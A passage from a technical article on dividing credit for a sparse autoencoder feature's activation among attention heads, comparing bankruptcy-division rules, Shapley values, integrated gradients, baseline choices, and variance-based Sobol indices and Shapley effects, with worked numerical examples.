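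The Talmud rule, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler formulated in 1985, applies equal awards to half-claims while the estate is below half the total claim, and equal losses above that point. They proved that applying a different solution concept, the nucleolus, to O'Neill's game gives this rule. The nucleolus makes the worst-off group's complaint as small as possible. The credits therefore depend on the solution concept as well as the game.

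The bankruptcy setting also shows what the Shapley value leaves out, because any part of a claim beyond the whole estate has no effect on the random arrival rule. Suppose head 1 contributes 30 instead of 3 and the bias is −31 instead of −4. The activation is still 2, every subset has the same value as before, and the Shapley values remain 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3, but the proportional credits become 1.82, 0.12 and 0.06.

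According to *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999), Aumann and Maschler defended a similar view for creditors, that the part of a claim beyond the firm's entire net worth may be irrelevant. For heads, ignoring the excess makes sense if credit should reflect which heads are necessary. Removing head 2 switches the feature off whether head 1 contributes 3 or 30, so the two heads are equally necessary in both cases. But if credit should reflect how much each head contributed to the sum, treating them as equals is misleading.

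### When the grouping of heads is a choice

Attention heads are real components of the model, but we need not treat each one as a separate player. Two heads that do the same job could count as one. A single head could count as several if we divide its contribution by source token, as Kissane and colleagues did with DFA. We could also replace the heads with many smaller ones, as He and colleagues did. A head's credit may therefore depend on how we define the players, a choice unrelated to what the model computes.

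Suppose we treat heads 2 and 3 as a single player with a contribution of 3. Neither this player nor head 1 can switch the feature on alone, and together they produce 2, so each gets a Shapley value of 1. As separate players, heads 2 and 3 got 5/6 + 1/3 = 7/6 in total. Merging them therefore lowers their joint credit by 1/6 and raises head 1's credit by the same amount, although the feature and the heads' contributions are unchanged. Under the proportional rule, heads 2 and 3 get 1 in total before and after the merger.

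Merging heads can also raise their combined credit. With a bias of −2, the activation is 4 and the Shapley values are 13/6, 7/6 and 2/3. Heads 2 and 3 together receive 11/6, and merging them raises this to 2. Thomson notes that the random arrival rule is self-dual, meaning that it divides what is missing in the same way as what is available. Changing the bias from −4 to −2 swaps the activation and the shortfall, so the merger that lost 1/6 now gains 1/6. No single correction for the number of heads in a group could remove both effects.

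De Frutos proves that the proportional rule is the only one under which no creditors can gain by merging or splitting their claims. O'Neill had already shown this under extra conditions, which de Frutos found to be unnecessary. A rule with this property must treat equal claims equally, because otherwise some creditors could gain by merging or splitting. If all the claims are split into a total of t equal pieces, each piece receives 1/t of the estate, so a creditor who holds s pieces receives s/t of it, which is the proportional share. An approximation argument covers claims that do not divide evenly. Llerena Garrés (2022) relaxes the requirement by allowing only identical creditors to merge and allowing creditors to split only into identical ones. This weaker requirement still leads to the proportional rule if larger claims never receive less or if awards vary continuously with claims.

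The same argument links the Shapley value to integrated gradients. If we split the three heads into six pieces that each contribute 1, all six have the same role in the game, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding up each head's pieces gives 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which are the integrated-gradients credits. Sprumont (2005), in *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, defines Aumann-Shapley prices this way when people order goods in whole units. Each unit is a player, and each person pays for the units they consume. An earlier working paper, *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), shows that this is the only method that satisfies additivity, the dummy property and immunity to merging and splitting.

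De Frutos's theorem concerns non-negative claims, but grouping doesn't affect the formula c_j × f/C even when some contributions are negative, because a group's credit is proportional to its total contribution. This is a strong reason to prefer integrated gradients for a ReLU feature when the grouping is arbitrary. The reason is weaker when a researcher plans to remove whole heads. Which components are necessary depends on which ones we remove together, and removing heads 2 and 3 together is a different intervention from removing either one. The credit should then change with the grouping, but this makes comparisons between models with different numbers of heads hard to interpret.

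### Choosing a baseline

So far, an absent head has contributed zero. More generally, let c′_j be the contribution that replaces c_j when head j is absent. The activation of a subset then depends on the differences c_j − c′_j and on a new bias, b + c′_1 + … + c′_n. Changing the baseline therefore changes both the claims and the bias. The credits add up to the activation on the token minus the activation at the baseline.

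Suppose the three heads contribute 1, 0 and 1 on an average token, so the feature is normally off. Measured from this baseline, this token's contributions are 2, 2 and 0, and the bias is −2. Heads 1 and 2 are both needed to switch the feature on, so each has a Shapley value of 1. The third head gets 0 because its contribution equals its average. Integrated gradients gives the same values because heads 1 and 2 differ from their averages by the same amount.

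Another token can also serve as the baseline. In an earlier example, head 1 always contributed 3 and head 3 always contributed 1, while head 2 contributed 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. If we explain a token on which the feature is on, using one on which it is off as the baseline, the only difference is head 2's contribution of 2.

| Baseline contributions | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
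|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 5/6, 5/6, 1/3 | 1, 2/3, 1/3 |
| 1, 0, 1 (average token) | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3, 0, 1 (token with the feature off) | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |

In this example, the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of method. Attributions against the zero baseline show how the heads built up the activation from nothing. Those against the average token show what was unusual here, and those against the comparison token show why the feature fired in one place and not in the other.

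The credit we get with a zero baseline depends on how we write down the SAE. Many SAEs subtract a fixed vector from their input. Suppose this vector accounts for 1, 0 and 1 of the three contributions. We can leave these amounts in the contributions and use a bias of −4, or subtract them first, which leaves contributions of 2, 2 and 0 and a bias of −2. Both versions compute the same activation on every token, but with a zero baseline, the Shapley values are 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3 in the first version and 1, 1 and 0 in the second. Sundararajan and Najmi require that the zero point and units of an input not affect its credit. Both methods meet this requirement only if we shift the baseline along with the input.

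A single reference token can be unusual, so Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a version that draws the baseline at random from a dataset and averages the credits. In the dataset above, half of the draws match the token we want to explain and give no credit to any head. The other half give head 2 a credit of 2, so its average credit is 1. This equals the token's activation of 2 minus the dataset average of 1. For a thresholded feature, averaging credits over randomly drawn baselines can give a different result from using the tokens' average contributions as a single baseline. If the feature fires on a few tokens, its average activation is positive, but its activation at the average contributions may well be zero.

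Another option, which doesn't replace any head's contribution, defines the value of a subset of heads as the feature's average activation over tokens in the data where those heads have the same outputs as on the token of interest. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can fail badly for continuous inputs. Head outputs are long vectors of real numbers, so two tokens rarely agree exactly on any of them. Once we fix the first head's output, only the original token remains, and the heads that join later add nothing. Averaging over orders then gives every head the same credit, even one whose encoder weights for the feature are all zero. In a linear model of diabetes progression, this method gave credit to the seven of ten variables that had no influence on the prediction.

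### Agreement between methods and causal effects

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether agreement among several methods should be reassuring, given that the credits depend on so many choices. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for computing or approximating Shapley values. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that predict whether a film review is positive, on the feature activations of an SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. They then attributed each probe's output to the SAE's features. This is a step later than the division discussed so far, which splits a single feature's activation among heads.

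SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler method that uses a single gradient all reduce to the same formula for the linear probe. The other probe had a hidden layer with ReLUs, so the methods could differ. Across 116 features, the rank correlation of score sizes was 0.80 between integrated gradients and the single gradient, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and the single gradient.

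To measure causal effects, the researchers raised one feature at a time and recorded how GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For the probe with ReLUs, the sizes of the scores correlated with the sizes of these effects at 0.28 for SHAP and integrated gradients and at 0.20 for the single gradient. The signed scores did not predict the direction of the effects. Their correlations were between −0.16 and −0.03, and none was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that they identify the causally important features.

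That conclusion holds, but the low correlations do not show that the attributions misdescribe the probe, because the attributions explain the probe's output and the interventions changed GPT-2's. A probe's output can depend on a feature that has little effect on which of the two words GPT-2 predicts.

The baseline may also explain part of the failure to predict direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed used average activations as the baseline because about 87% of the SAE's activations are zero, and with a zero baseline the single-gradient method would give every inactive feature a score of zero. They averaged the signed scores over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, the result is the feature's weight times the difference between its average activation in these reviews and in 100 background reviews. Both sets came from the same collection, so this difference is probably mostly sampling noise, and the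 score can easily have the opposite sign from the weight. The linear probe's weights predicted the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41. SHAP scores for individual reviews also did better than the averaged ones, but counting only active features, their correlation with direction was just 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other probe.

In a second test, the researchers made small edits to 100 pairs of sentences and checked whether the scores picked out the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 when they added a short clause with a sentiment word, but only 0.52 when they deleted such a word.

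For heads and a single SAE feature, part of this problem disappears, because the contributions are enough to calculate how removing a head changes the activation. In the running example, the single-head drops of 2, 2 and 1 add up to 5, so credits that add up to 2 can't match all of them. The Shapley values at least rank the heads in the same order as the drops, with heads 1 and 2 tied, whereas integrated gradients ranks head 1 above head 2.

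## Functional ANOVA, Sobol indices and Shapley effects

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) attributes the variation in a feature's activation across tokens to the attention heads. It splits the activation into one term for each head and one for each group of heads. A term's Sobol index is its share of the total variance. Shapley effects divide each group term's share among the heads in that group, so that each head gets a single share.

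### Main effects and interactions

Analysis of variance began in agriculture. Owen (2016), in *Sobol’ Indices*, starts from Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 potato study and makes up yields for four varieties and three fertilisers. The average yield is 123 kg. The third fertiliser has a main effect of 19.4 kg, meaning that it raises the yield by that much on average, and the fourth variety has a main effect of 13.3 kg. Adding both effects to the average gives 155.7 kg, but the fourth variety yields 145 kg with the third fertiliser, so this combination has an interaction of −10.7 kg.

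Functional ANOVA does the same for a function of any number of inputs. Wassily Hoeffding published the decomposition in 1948, and Ilya Sobol derived it differently in 1969. Here the function is the activation f and the inputs are the head contributions c_1, …, c_n. The calculation is simplest if the contributions vary independently over tokens. Heads in a real model process the same text, so their contributions are usually correlated, and the variances of the terms then generally don't sum to the variance of f.

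The first term is the average activation over all tokens:

f_∅ = E[f]

Each head's term is the amount by which the average changes once we know that head's contribution:

f_j = E[f | c_j] − f_∅

A pair's term is what remains of the average, given both contributions, after we subtract the terms already found:

f_jk = E[f | c_j, c_k] − f_j − f_k − f_∅

For a larger group, we likewise take the average activation given the contributions of all heads in the group, then subtract the terms of every smaller group inside it. The term for all n heads is whatever remains, so the terms add up to f exactly on every token.

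### A feature that needs both heads

The smallest example with a threshold has two heads. Each contributes 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and the bias is −1. The activation is 1 when both heads contribute 1, and 0 otherwise.

If q = 0.5, the feature fires on a quarter of tokens, so the mean is 0.25. When head 1 is on, the feature fires half the time, which is 0.25 above the mean. When head 1 is off, the feature never fires, which is 0.25 below the mean. The same holds for head 2. The pair's term is what remains of the feature's value after subtracting the mean and both heads' terms.

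| Heads on | Mean | Head 1 | Head 2 | Pair | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Only head 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Only head 2 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

If we multiply any two of the three middle columns row by row, the products average to zero, which means the terms are orthogonal. This holds for any function of independent inputs, because a term averages to zero over each of its own heads while the others stay fixed. For any two different terms, at least one head belongs to only one of them, and averaging their product over that head gives zero. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariances. Here the covariances are all zero, so the variance of f is the sum of the variances of its terms.

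In the table, each of the three terms has a variance of 0.0625. They sum to 0.1875, the variance of an activation that is 1 on a quarter of tokens and 0 on the rest. Head 1, head 2 and their interaction each explain a third of this variance.

For any q, head 1's term is q(c_1 − q) and the pair's term is (c_1 − q)(c_2 − q). Their variances are q³(1 − q) and q²(1 − q)², and the total is q²(1 − q²). Dividing by the total gives

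share of each head = q / (1 + q)

share of the interaction = (1 − q) / (1 + q)

At q = 0.1, each head explains 9% of the variance and their interaction explains 82%. Learning that head 1 is on raises the chance that the feature fires from 1% to only 10%, so neither head predicts the activation well without the other. With a bias of zero, the activation would be c_1 + c_2, each head would explain half of the variance and the interaction would vanish. The heads do the same thing in both cases, so the interaction comes entirely from the bias and the threshold.

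In this example f equals the product of the two contributions, and a product is pure interaction only if both inputs average zero. Mohammadi, Challenor and Prieur (2022), in *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R*, analyse a function that contains X_2 × X_3, where both inputs range uniformly from 0 to 1. They list the exact share of the variance that each input explains alone as zero, but their simulations give 0.018. The simulations are right because the average of X_2 × X_3 for a known X_2 is X_2/2, which varies with X_2.

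### First-order, closed and total indices

The first-order index of head j is the share of variance that its own term explains:

S_j = Var(E[f | c_j]) / Var(f)

It is also the proportion by which the variance would fall, on average, if we held the head's contribution fixed. The closed index extends this to a set of heads u. It includes the terms of all the heads in the set and all interactions among them:

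closed index of u = Var(E[f | c_u]) / Var(f)

The total index adds up every term that involves head j, including all its interactions:

T_j = 1 − (closed index of all the other heads)

Equivalently, T_j is the share of variance that remains, on average, if we fix every head except j. A high first-order index shows that a head matters, but a low one doesn't show that it is unimportant. For that we need a low total index, which means we could freeze the head's contribution at a constant with little effect on the feature. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) reports on a model of California house prices in which median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong one through interactions, particularly with latitude and longitude.

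Suppose each of the three heads in the running example is on for half of the tokens, independently of the others. Heads 1, 2 and 3 contribute 3, 2 and 1 when they are on, and the bias is −4. The activation is 1 if only heads 1 and 2 are on, 2 if all three are on, and 0 otherwise. The terms for head 1, head 2 and their pair each have a variance of 9/64. The other four terms each have a variance of 1/64, so the total variance is 31/64.

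Heads 1 and 2 each have a first-order index of 9/31, or 29%, and head 3 has a first-order index of 1/31, or 3%. The closed index of heads 1 and 2 together is 27/31, or 87%, so the total index of head 3 is the remaining 4/31, or 13%. Heads 1 and 2 each have a total index of 20/31, or 65%.

The first-order indices add up to 61% because they omit the interactions, and the total indices add up to 142% because they count each interaction once for every head in it, so neither kind of index divides up the variance. In general, with independent inputs, the first-order indices sum to at most one and the total indices to at least one. Both sums equal one only if there are no interactions. Owen calls the sum of the total indices the mean dimension, since it is the average number of inputs per term, weighted by variance. For the two-head feature it is 2/(1 + q), which rises from 1.33 to 1.82 as q falls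 from 0.5 to 0.1.

### Shapley effects

To get shares that add up to one, we can treat the heads as players again, this time in a game where a set of heads is worth its closed index. Owen proved in 2014 that, for independent inputs, the Shapley value of this game divides each interaction equally among its members:

Shapley effect of head j = S_j + (half of each pair term's share) + (a third of each triple term's share) + …

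where the sum runs over the groups that include head j. The name comes from Song, Nelson and Staum, who extended the measure to dependent inputs in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*.

| Head | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 46% | 65% |
| 2 | 29% | 46% | 65% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Sum | 61% | 100% | 142% |

A head's Shapley effect always lies between its first-order and total indices, because it includes part of each interaction involving that head, while the first-order index includes none and the total index includes all. *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) gives a tighter upper limit, the average of the two indices. This limit holds because each interaction involves at least two heads, so no head receives more than half of it.

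These limits depend on variance never being negative. In another of Owen's examples, three people can each earn 4 million francs alone. A and B together earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. A adds 4 million whether working alone or joining the other two, yet A's Shapley value is 4.5 million. The interaction term for all three is −3 million, which is possible for earnings but not for a share of variance.

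### Is an equal split justified?

The Shapley axioms split each interaction's variance equally among the heads involved. Under these axioms, each interaction is a separate game in which a set of heads is worth the interaction's variance if it includes all the heads involved, and zero otherwise. The interaction disappears whichever of these heads is missing, so they are interchangeable, and the symmetry axiom gives them equal credit.

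But members of a group can differ in other ways. Suppose that in the two-head feature, head 1 is on for 90% of tokens and head 2 for only 10%. Head 1 then explains 1% of the variance alone, head 2 explains 89%, and the interaction explains 10%. Splitting the interaction equally gives the heads 6% and 94%, while splitting it in proportion to what they explain alone gives 1% and 99%. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) contrasts the "egalitarian" Shapley effects with proportional marginal effects, which give more to inputs that are worth more in every coalition. For two heads, proportional marginal effects divide the whole variance in proportion to the total indices, which gives 10% and 90%. All three divisions add up to 100%, and the variance doesn't determine which to use. Equal splitting is reasonable because the interaction depends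 equally on each of its members, but choosing it is a decision about what credit should mean.

More seriously, splitting the interaction hides it. In the original two-head feature, both Shapley effects are 50% at every value of q, but they are also 50% when the bias is zero and there is no interaction. Shapley effects alone therefore can't distinguish a feature that adds two independent signals from one that requires both. Rabitti and Borgonovo, in *A Shapley--Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*, make the same point about Shapley effects for single inputs and propose a separate index for interactions.

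This is a good reason to report interactions undivided, at least when they are large. A layer with 12 heads has 66 pair terms and 4,095 terms in all, too many to list. Reporting the first-order and total index of each head takes only 24 numbers. The gap between a head's two indices shows how much variance it shares with other heads, but not which heads it shares the variance with or how many at once. Song, Nelson and Staum also found that the two indices can mislead, even together, if the inputs interact or depend on each other. A practical compromise would be to report first-order indices, total indices and the largest pair terms, and to add Shapley effects when the shares need to sum to 100%.

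### Limits of variance-based credit

All of these indices measure variance, so they don't show whether a head raises or lowers the feature. Suppose the bias is 1, and head A contributes 1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. Head B, independently, contributes −1 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The pre-activation never falls below zero, so the threshold has no effect. Each head explains half of the variance and gets the same indices, even though head B only suppresses the feature.

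A constant contribution gets no credit however large it is, as with the head in an earlier example that always contributed 3. In the two-head feature, head 1's total index falls gradually towards zero as the head goes from being on half of the time to nearly always, although the feature requires it as much as before.

The indices therefore describe a feature on a particular dataset. If each head is on for half of the tokens in computer code and a tenth of the tokens in news articles, their interaction accounts for 33% of the variance in the code and 82% in the articles, even though the weights are the same. An index is hard to interpret without its dataset, and comparing two features is only fair if we measure both on the same tokens.

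Finally, an index is an average over the dataset, so it can't explain why the feature fired on one token.

### The same terms at a single token

Each ANOVA term has a signed value on every token. We lose the signs and the per-token values only when we take variances. Here are the values for the two-head feature at q = 0.1, where the mean activation is 0.01.

| Heads on | Head 1 term | Head 2 term | Pair term | Shapley value, head 1 | Shapley value, head 2 |
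|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Only head 1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.045 | −0.055 |
| Neither | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

The Shapley values in the last two columns again give each head its own term and half of the pair's term. *PDD-SHAP* (2022) points out that Owen's proof uses no special property of variance, so equal splitting also works for the values of the terms. On each token, the credits add up to the activation minus its mean.

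These are the Shapley values for the previous section's averaged baseline, which averages credits over randomly drawn baseline tokens. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2022) shows that the averaged credits equal the Shapley values of a single game in which each subset's value is its average activation over the draws. If the heads are independent, that average activation is E[f | c_u], from which the ANOVA terms are built. If the heads are dependent, the Shapley values still divide each of the game's terms equally among the heads involved, but these are no longer ANOVA terms.

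In the second row of the table, the feature is off, and both heads would have a Shapley value of zero with a zero baseline. With the averaged baseline, head 1 gets positive credit because it made the feature more likely than usual to fire, and head 2 gets negative credit because its absence kept the feature off.

A head's Shapley effect is the average over all tokens of its local Shapley value times the feature's activation, divided by the variance of f. In the example, the feature is active only on the 1% of tokens where both heads are on, so the average is 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.00495. Dividing by the variance, 0.0099, gives 50%. The relation holds for any independent heads. Local Shapley values average zero, so the average product is a covariance, and because the ANOVA terms are orthogonal, only each term's covariance with itself contributes. This generalises the covariance shares introduced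 for the pre-activation, with local Shapley values in place of the contributions. Since inactive tokens add nothing to the average, the Shapley effects of a sparse feature depend only on the head credits at its active tokens and on the variance of f, although computing those credits requires contributions from the whole dataset.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) concludes that one global set of terms is enough to explain every individual prediction. Researchers can also show the local terms undivided. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) does this for several models, from one with no interactions to an eight-dimensional checkerboard function.

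For example, Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the sentiment score on its own, yet its Shapley value was positive. It had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable", which fits its role in reversing a criticism. The Shapley value alone doesn't show that "but" has a negative effect by itself or that its positive effect comes from these interactions.

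### Sobol indices in explaining neural networks

*Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) is an early use of Sobol indices to explain neural networks. The method places an 11-by-11 grid over an image, fades each region towards grey by a random amount and records how the classifier's score changes. Each region's total index measures its importance. The variation comes from the random masks rather than from a dataset, so the indices explain a single prediction. The masks are independent by design, which avoids the problem of correlated inputs.

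Fel and colleagues noted that the indices have no sign, so they made a signed version by masking each region alone and checking whether the score rose or fell. When they removed the highest-ranked regions first, one image classifier's score fell faster with the unsigned ranking than with the signed one. But the signed version did better in some tests on images with several kinds of objects.

Their test on film reviews shows how much the results depend on the way the input is varied. When the masks removed half of the words on average, the method identified the important words less well than removing one word at a time. The two methods performed similarly for the language model BERT when the researchers removed only about 5% of the words. Interpreto, a software library for explaining language models, now includes *Sobol Attribution*, which offers first-order and total indices for words and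 tokens.

Later work applied the indices to learned concepts, which are closer to SAE features. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) factorises the activations of an image classifier into a small set of concepts, scales each concept by a random amount between 0 and 1, and computes its total index for the classifier's output. When a classifier labelled an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants. Over more than 100,000 images, removing or adding concepts in order of their total indices changed the output faster than following the order from TCAV, an older gradient-based method. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't test whether the shares of variance are meaningful.

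*FACE* (2025) uses the same measure to rank the concepts it extracts, and *Conceptualizing Uncertainty* (Roberts et al., 2025) builds on such concept methods to explain why a model is uncertain. In all of this work, the concepts are the inputs, and the model's output varies with them. Dividing credit for a feature among heads instead treats the feature as the output.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) is the closest work on transformers. It estimates a version of the total index for each attention and MLP layer by replacing the layer's output with its output on a similar prompt. The index is computed for how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. On factual questions, the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small ranked first of 24 layers, although three standard methods ranked it between ninth and thirteenth. Among single heads in the last three layers, head 9.8 ranked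 first, and earlier studies had already linked it to recalling facts. Because a total index includes every interaction in full, these rankings cannot show whether a component acts alone or only together with others.

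## When interactions between heads dominate

In the previous section's two-head feature, which fires only when both heads are active, the interaction's share of the variance rose from 33% to 82% as the heads became active less often. A real layer has more heads, and their contributions take many values. If we assume these contributions are independent and normally distributed, we can calculate the interaction share exactly for any number of heads. Under this assumption, interactions explain most of a rare feature's variance unless a single head supplies nearly all the variation in the pre-activation. With other distributions, a rare feature can have almost no interactions.

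### A formula for normal contributions

Let the pre-activation s have mean m and standard deviation σ over the dataset. A ReLU feature fires when s is above zero, so the threshold lies t = −m/σ standard deviations above the mean. If Z = (s − m)/σ, then Z is a standard normal variable and

f = σ × max(0, Z − t)

The firing rate is Q(t), the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. It is 50% at t = 0, 1% at t = 2.33 and 0.1% at t = 3.09. The factor σ cancels from every share of variance, so we can set it to 1.

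Take any set of heads, and let r be the share of Var(s) that comes from the set. We can write Z as √r × X + √(1 − r) × Y, where X depends only on the heads in the set, Y depends only on the other heads, and both are standard normal. The set's closed variance is the variance of E[f | X], the average activation given the set's contribution.

Hermite polynomials make this average easy to calculate. The first four are He_0 = 1, He_1 = z, He_2 = z² − 1 and He_3 = z³ − 3z. If z is standard normal, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero, and the square of He_k averages to k!. We can write the activation as a sum of terms a_k × He_k(Z)/√(k!), where the coefficient a_k measures how much of the k-th polynomial the activation contains. Averaging over Y turns He_k(Z) into r^(k/2) × He_k(X), so

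closed variance of the set = a_1² r + a_2² r² + a_3² r³ + …

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the same expansion to estimate a random network's average output without running the network on samples. Its formula for the covariance of two activations has the same form, with the covariance of the two pre-activations in place of r. The formulas are related because, if the set's heads contribute the same amounts on two tokens while all other heads vary independently, the two pre-activations have correlation r and the covariance of the two activations is the set's closed variance.

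The coefficients for a ReLU are

a_1 = Q(t)

a_k = He_(k−2)(t) × φ(t) / √(k!) for k = 2, 3, …

where φ(t) = exp(−t²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve at t. They follow from integration by parts, which moves derivatives from the polynomial to the ReLU. The ReLU's first derivative is 1 when the feature is on and 0 when it is off, and its average is the firing rate Q(t). The second derivative is a spike at the threshold, so only the values of the polynomial and the normal curve at t matter. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations* (2021) gives equivalent coefficients for any bias.

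Setting r = 1 gives the variance of the activation. Hoyt and Owen (2019), in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions*, derive it in closed form:

Var(f) = (1 + t²) Q(t) − t φ(t) − (φ(t) − t Q(t))²

At t = 0 this is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or 0.341. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) gives a series for the average product of two ReLUs that confirms the first coefficients at this threshold. The series starts with 1/(2π) + ρ/4, where ρ is the correlation between the ReLUs' inputs, so a_1² is 1/4.

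The powers of r determine how much variance single heads can explain. Suppose n heads each supply 1/n of Var(s). Their first terms add up to n × a_1²/n = a_1², the same as for all heads together. But their second terms add up to only a_2²/n, and their third terms to a_3²/n². Interactions between heads account for the rest. When there are many small heads, their individual effects therefore explain little beyond the linear share, a_1²/Var(f).

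### Twelve equal heads

If each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small supplies a twelfth of Var(s), the formula gives the following indices.

| Firing rate | Threshold t | First-order index of one head | Total index of one head | Sum of the 12 first-order indices | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 6.3% | 11% | 75% | 25% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.5% | 18% | 31% | 69% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.53% | 28% | 6.4% | 93.6% |
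| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.09% | 37% | 1.1% | 98.9% |

SAE features usually belong near the bottom of the table. In most of the GPT-2 Small layers that Kissane and colleagues studied, between 15 and 21 features are active on an average token. The layer 1 SAE has 20 active features out of 24,576, so its average feature fires on 0.08% of tokens. Their Gemma-2B SAE has 90 active features out of 16,384, so its average feature fires on 0.55% of tokens. These averages include features that never fire, so the average rate among features that do fire is somewhat higher.

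At a firing rate of 1%, if we fix 11 of the 12 heads, the remaining head still accounts for 28% of the variance on average, even though its first-order index is negligible. The Shapley effects are 8.3% in every row because the heads are interchangeable, so they don't show the change from mostly separate effects to mostly joint ones.

We would not learn much from the pair terms either. At a firing rate of 1%, the 66 pairs together explain 24% of the variance, and groups of three or more heads explain 70%. Reporting the largest pair terms, as the previous section suggests, is therefore useful only when a few heads account for most of the variance.

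A simple argument explains the low first-order indices. Suppose a head's contribution rises by a small amount δ. The activation rises by δ on tokens where the feature is on and stays at zero on nearly all the others, so on average it rises by δ times the firing rate p. The head's first-order variance is then about p² × Var(c_j), and for all the heads together it is about p² × Var(s). The variance of a rare feature is roughly p times the average squared activation on active tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

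sum of first-order indices ≈ p × Var(s) / (average f² on active tokens)

At a firing rate of 1%, the average f² on active tokens is 0.21 times Var(s), which gives 4.7%. This is close to the exact linear share of 4.8%. It is below the 6.4% in the table because a head with a twelfth of the variance can change the firing rate noticeably. The argument also holds for non-normal distributions, as long as each head is so weak that none of its contributions changes the firing rate much.

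Hoyt and Owen proved that the mean dimension (the sum of the total indices) of a ReLU function of this kind can't exceed 1/Var(f), in the units used here, however many inputs it has. At t = 0 the bound is 2.93. A simulation with 2^27 equal inputs gave 1.47, almost exactly half the bound.

The Hermite coefficients explain the factor of two. With very many equal heads, the k-th term belongs almost entirely to groups of k heads, so the mean dimension is the sum of k × a_k² divided by Var(f). That sum equals the average squared slope of the ReLU, which is the firing rate Q(t), whereas the bound uses a slope of 1 everywhere. The mean dimension is therefore Q(t)/Var(f). It rises to 4.7 at a firing rate of 1% and 6.9 at 0.1%, so the average interaction involves more heads as the feature gets rarer. *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) similarly concludes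 from these coefficients that a ReLU correlates less with low-degree polynomials as its bias becomes more negative.

### One strong head

Equal heads are the extreme case. Suppose instead that head A supplies 80% of Var(s) and head B supplies 20%, and that the feature fires on 1% of tokens. Head A's closed variance (r = 0.8) is then 46% of the total, and head B's (r = 0.2) is 2%.

| Head | Share of Var(s) | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
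|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 46% | 98% | 72% |
| B | 20% | 2% | 54% | 28% |

Since there are only two heads, the variance they don't explain separately, here 52%, comes from their interaction. Owen and Prieur's formula for two inputs gives head A a Shapley effect of (1 + 0.46 − 0.02)/2, or 72%, and head B the remaining 28%. Linear attribution by covariance shares would give a similar split of 80% and 20%. Neither split shows that head B explains almost none of the variance alone but more than half when its interaction with head A is included.

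This is because head A's contribution alone rarely determines the feature's activation. To reach the threshold on its own, the contribution must be at least 2.6 of its standard deviations above its mean. The feature often fires on tokens where head A falls slightly short and head B makes up the difference. Even on tokens where head A would be enough, head B can change the size of the activation.

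A head with 94% of Var(s) has a first-order index of 78% and a total index above 99%. The other heads together explain 0.4% of the feature's variance by themselves and 22% with their interactions, although they account for only 6% of Var(s). The "board" feature may be an example, but head 1.6's 94% credit for it compares average squares rather than variances, so we can't infer r from it. If r were 94% and the contributions were normal, attributing the feature to one head would be reasonable but would leave out about a fifth of its variance.

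### Heads that can each fire the feature alone

Rarity doesn't make interactions dominate if one head can cross the threshold by itself. Suppose two heads each independently contribute 2 on a random 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and the bias is −1. The activation is 1 if one head is on and 3 if both are on. The bias is subtracted only once, so together the heads produce 1 more than the sum of their separate effects.

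This extra 1 is the only source of interaction. If q is the probability that a head is on, each head's own term has variance (1 + q)² × q(1 − q), and the pair's term has variance q²(1 − q)². At q = 0.1 these are 0.1089 and 0.0081, so the interaction explains 3.6% of the total variance, compared with 82% when the feature is active only if both heads are on.

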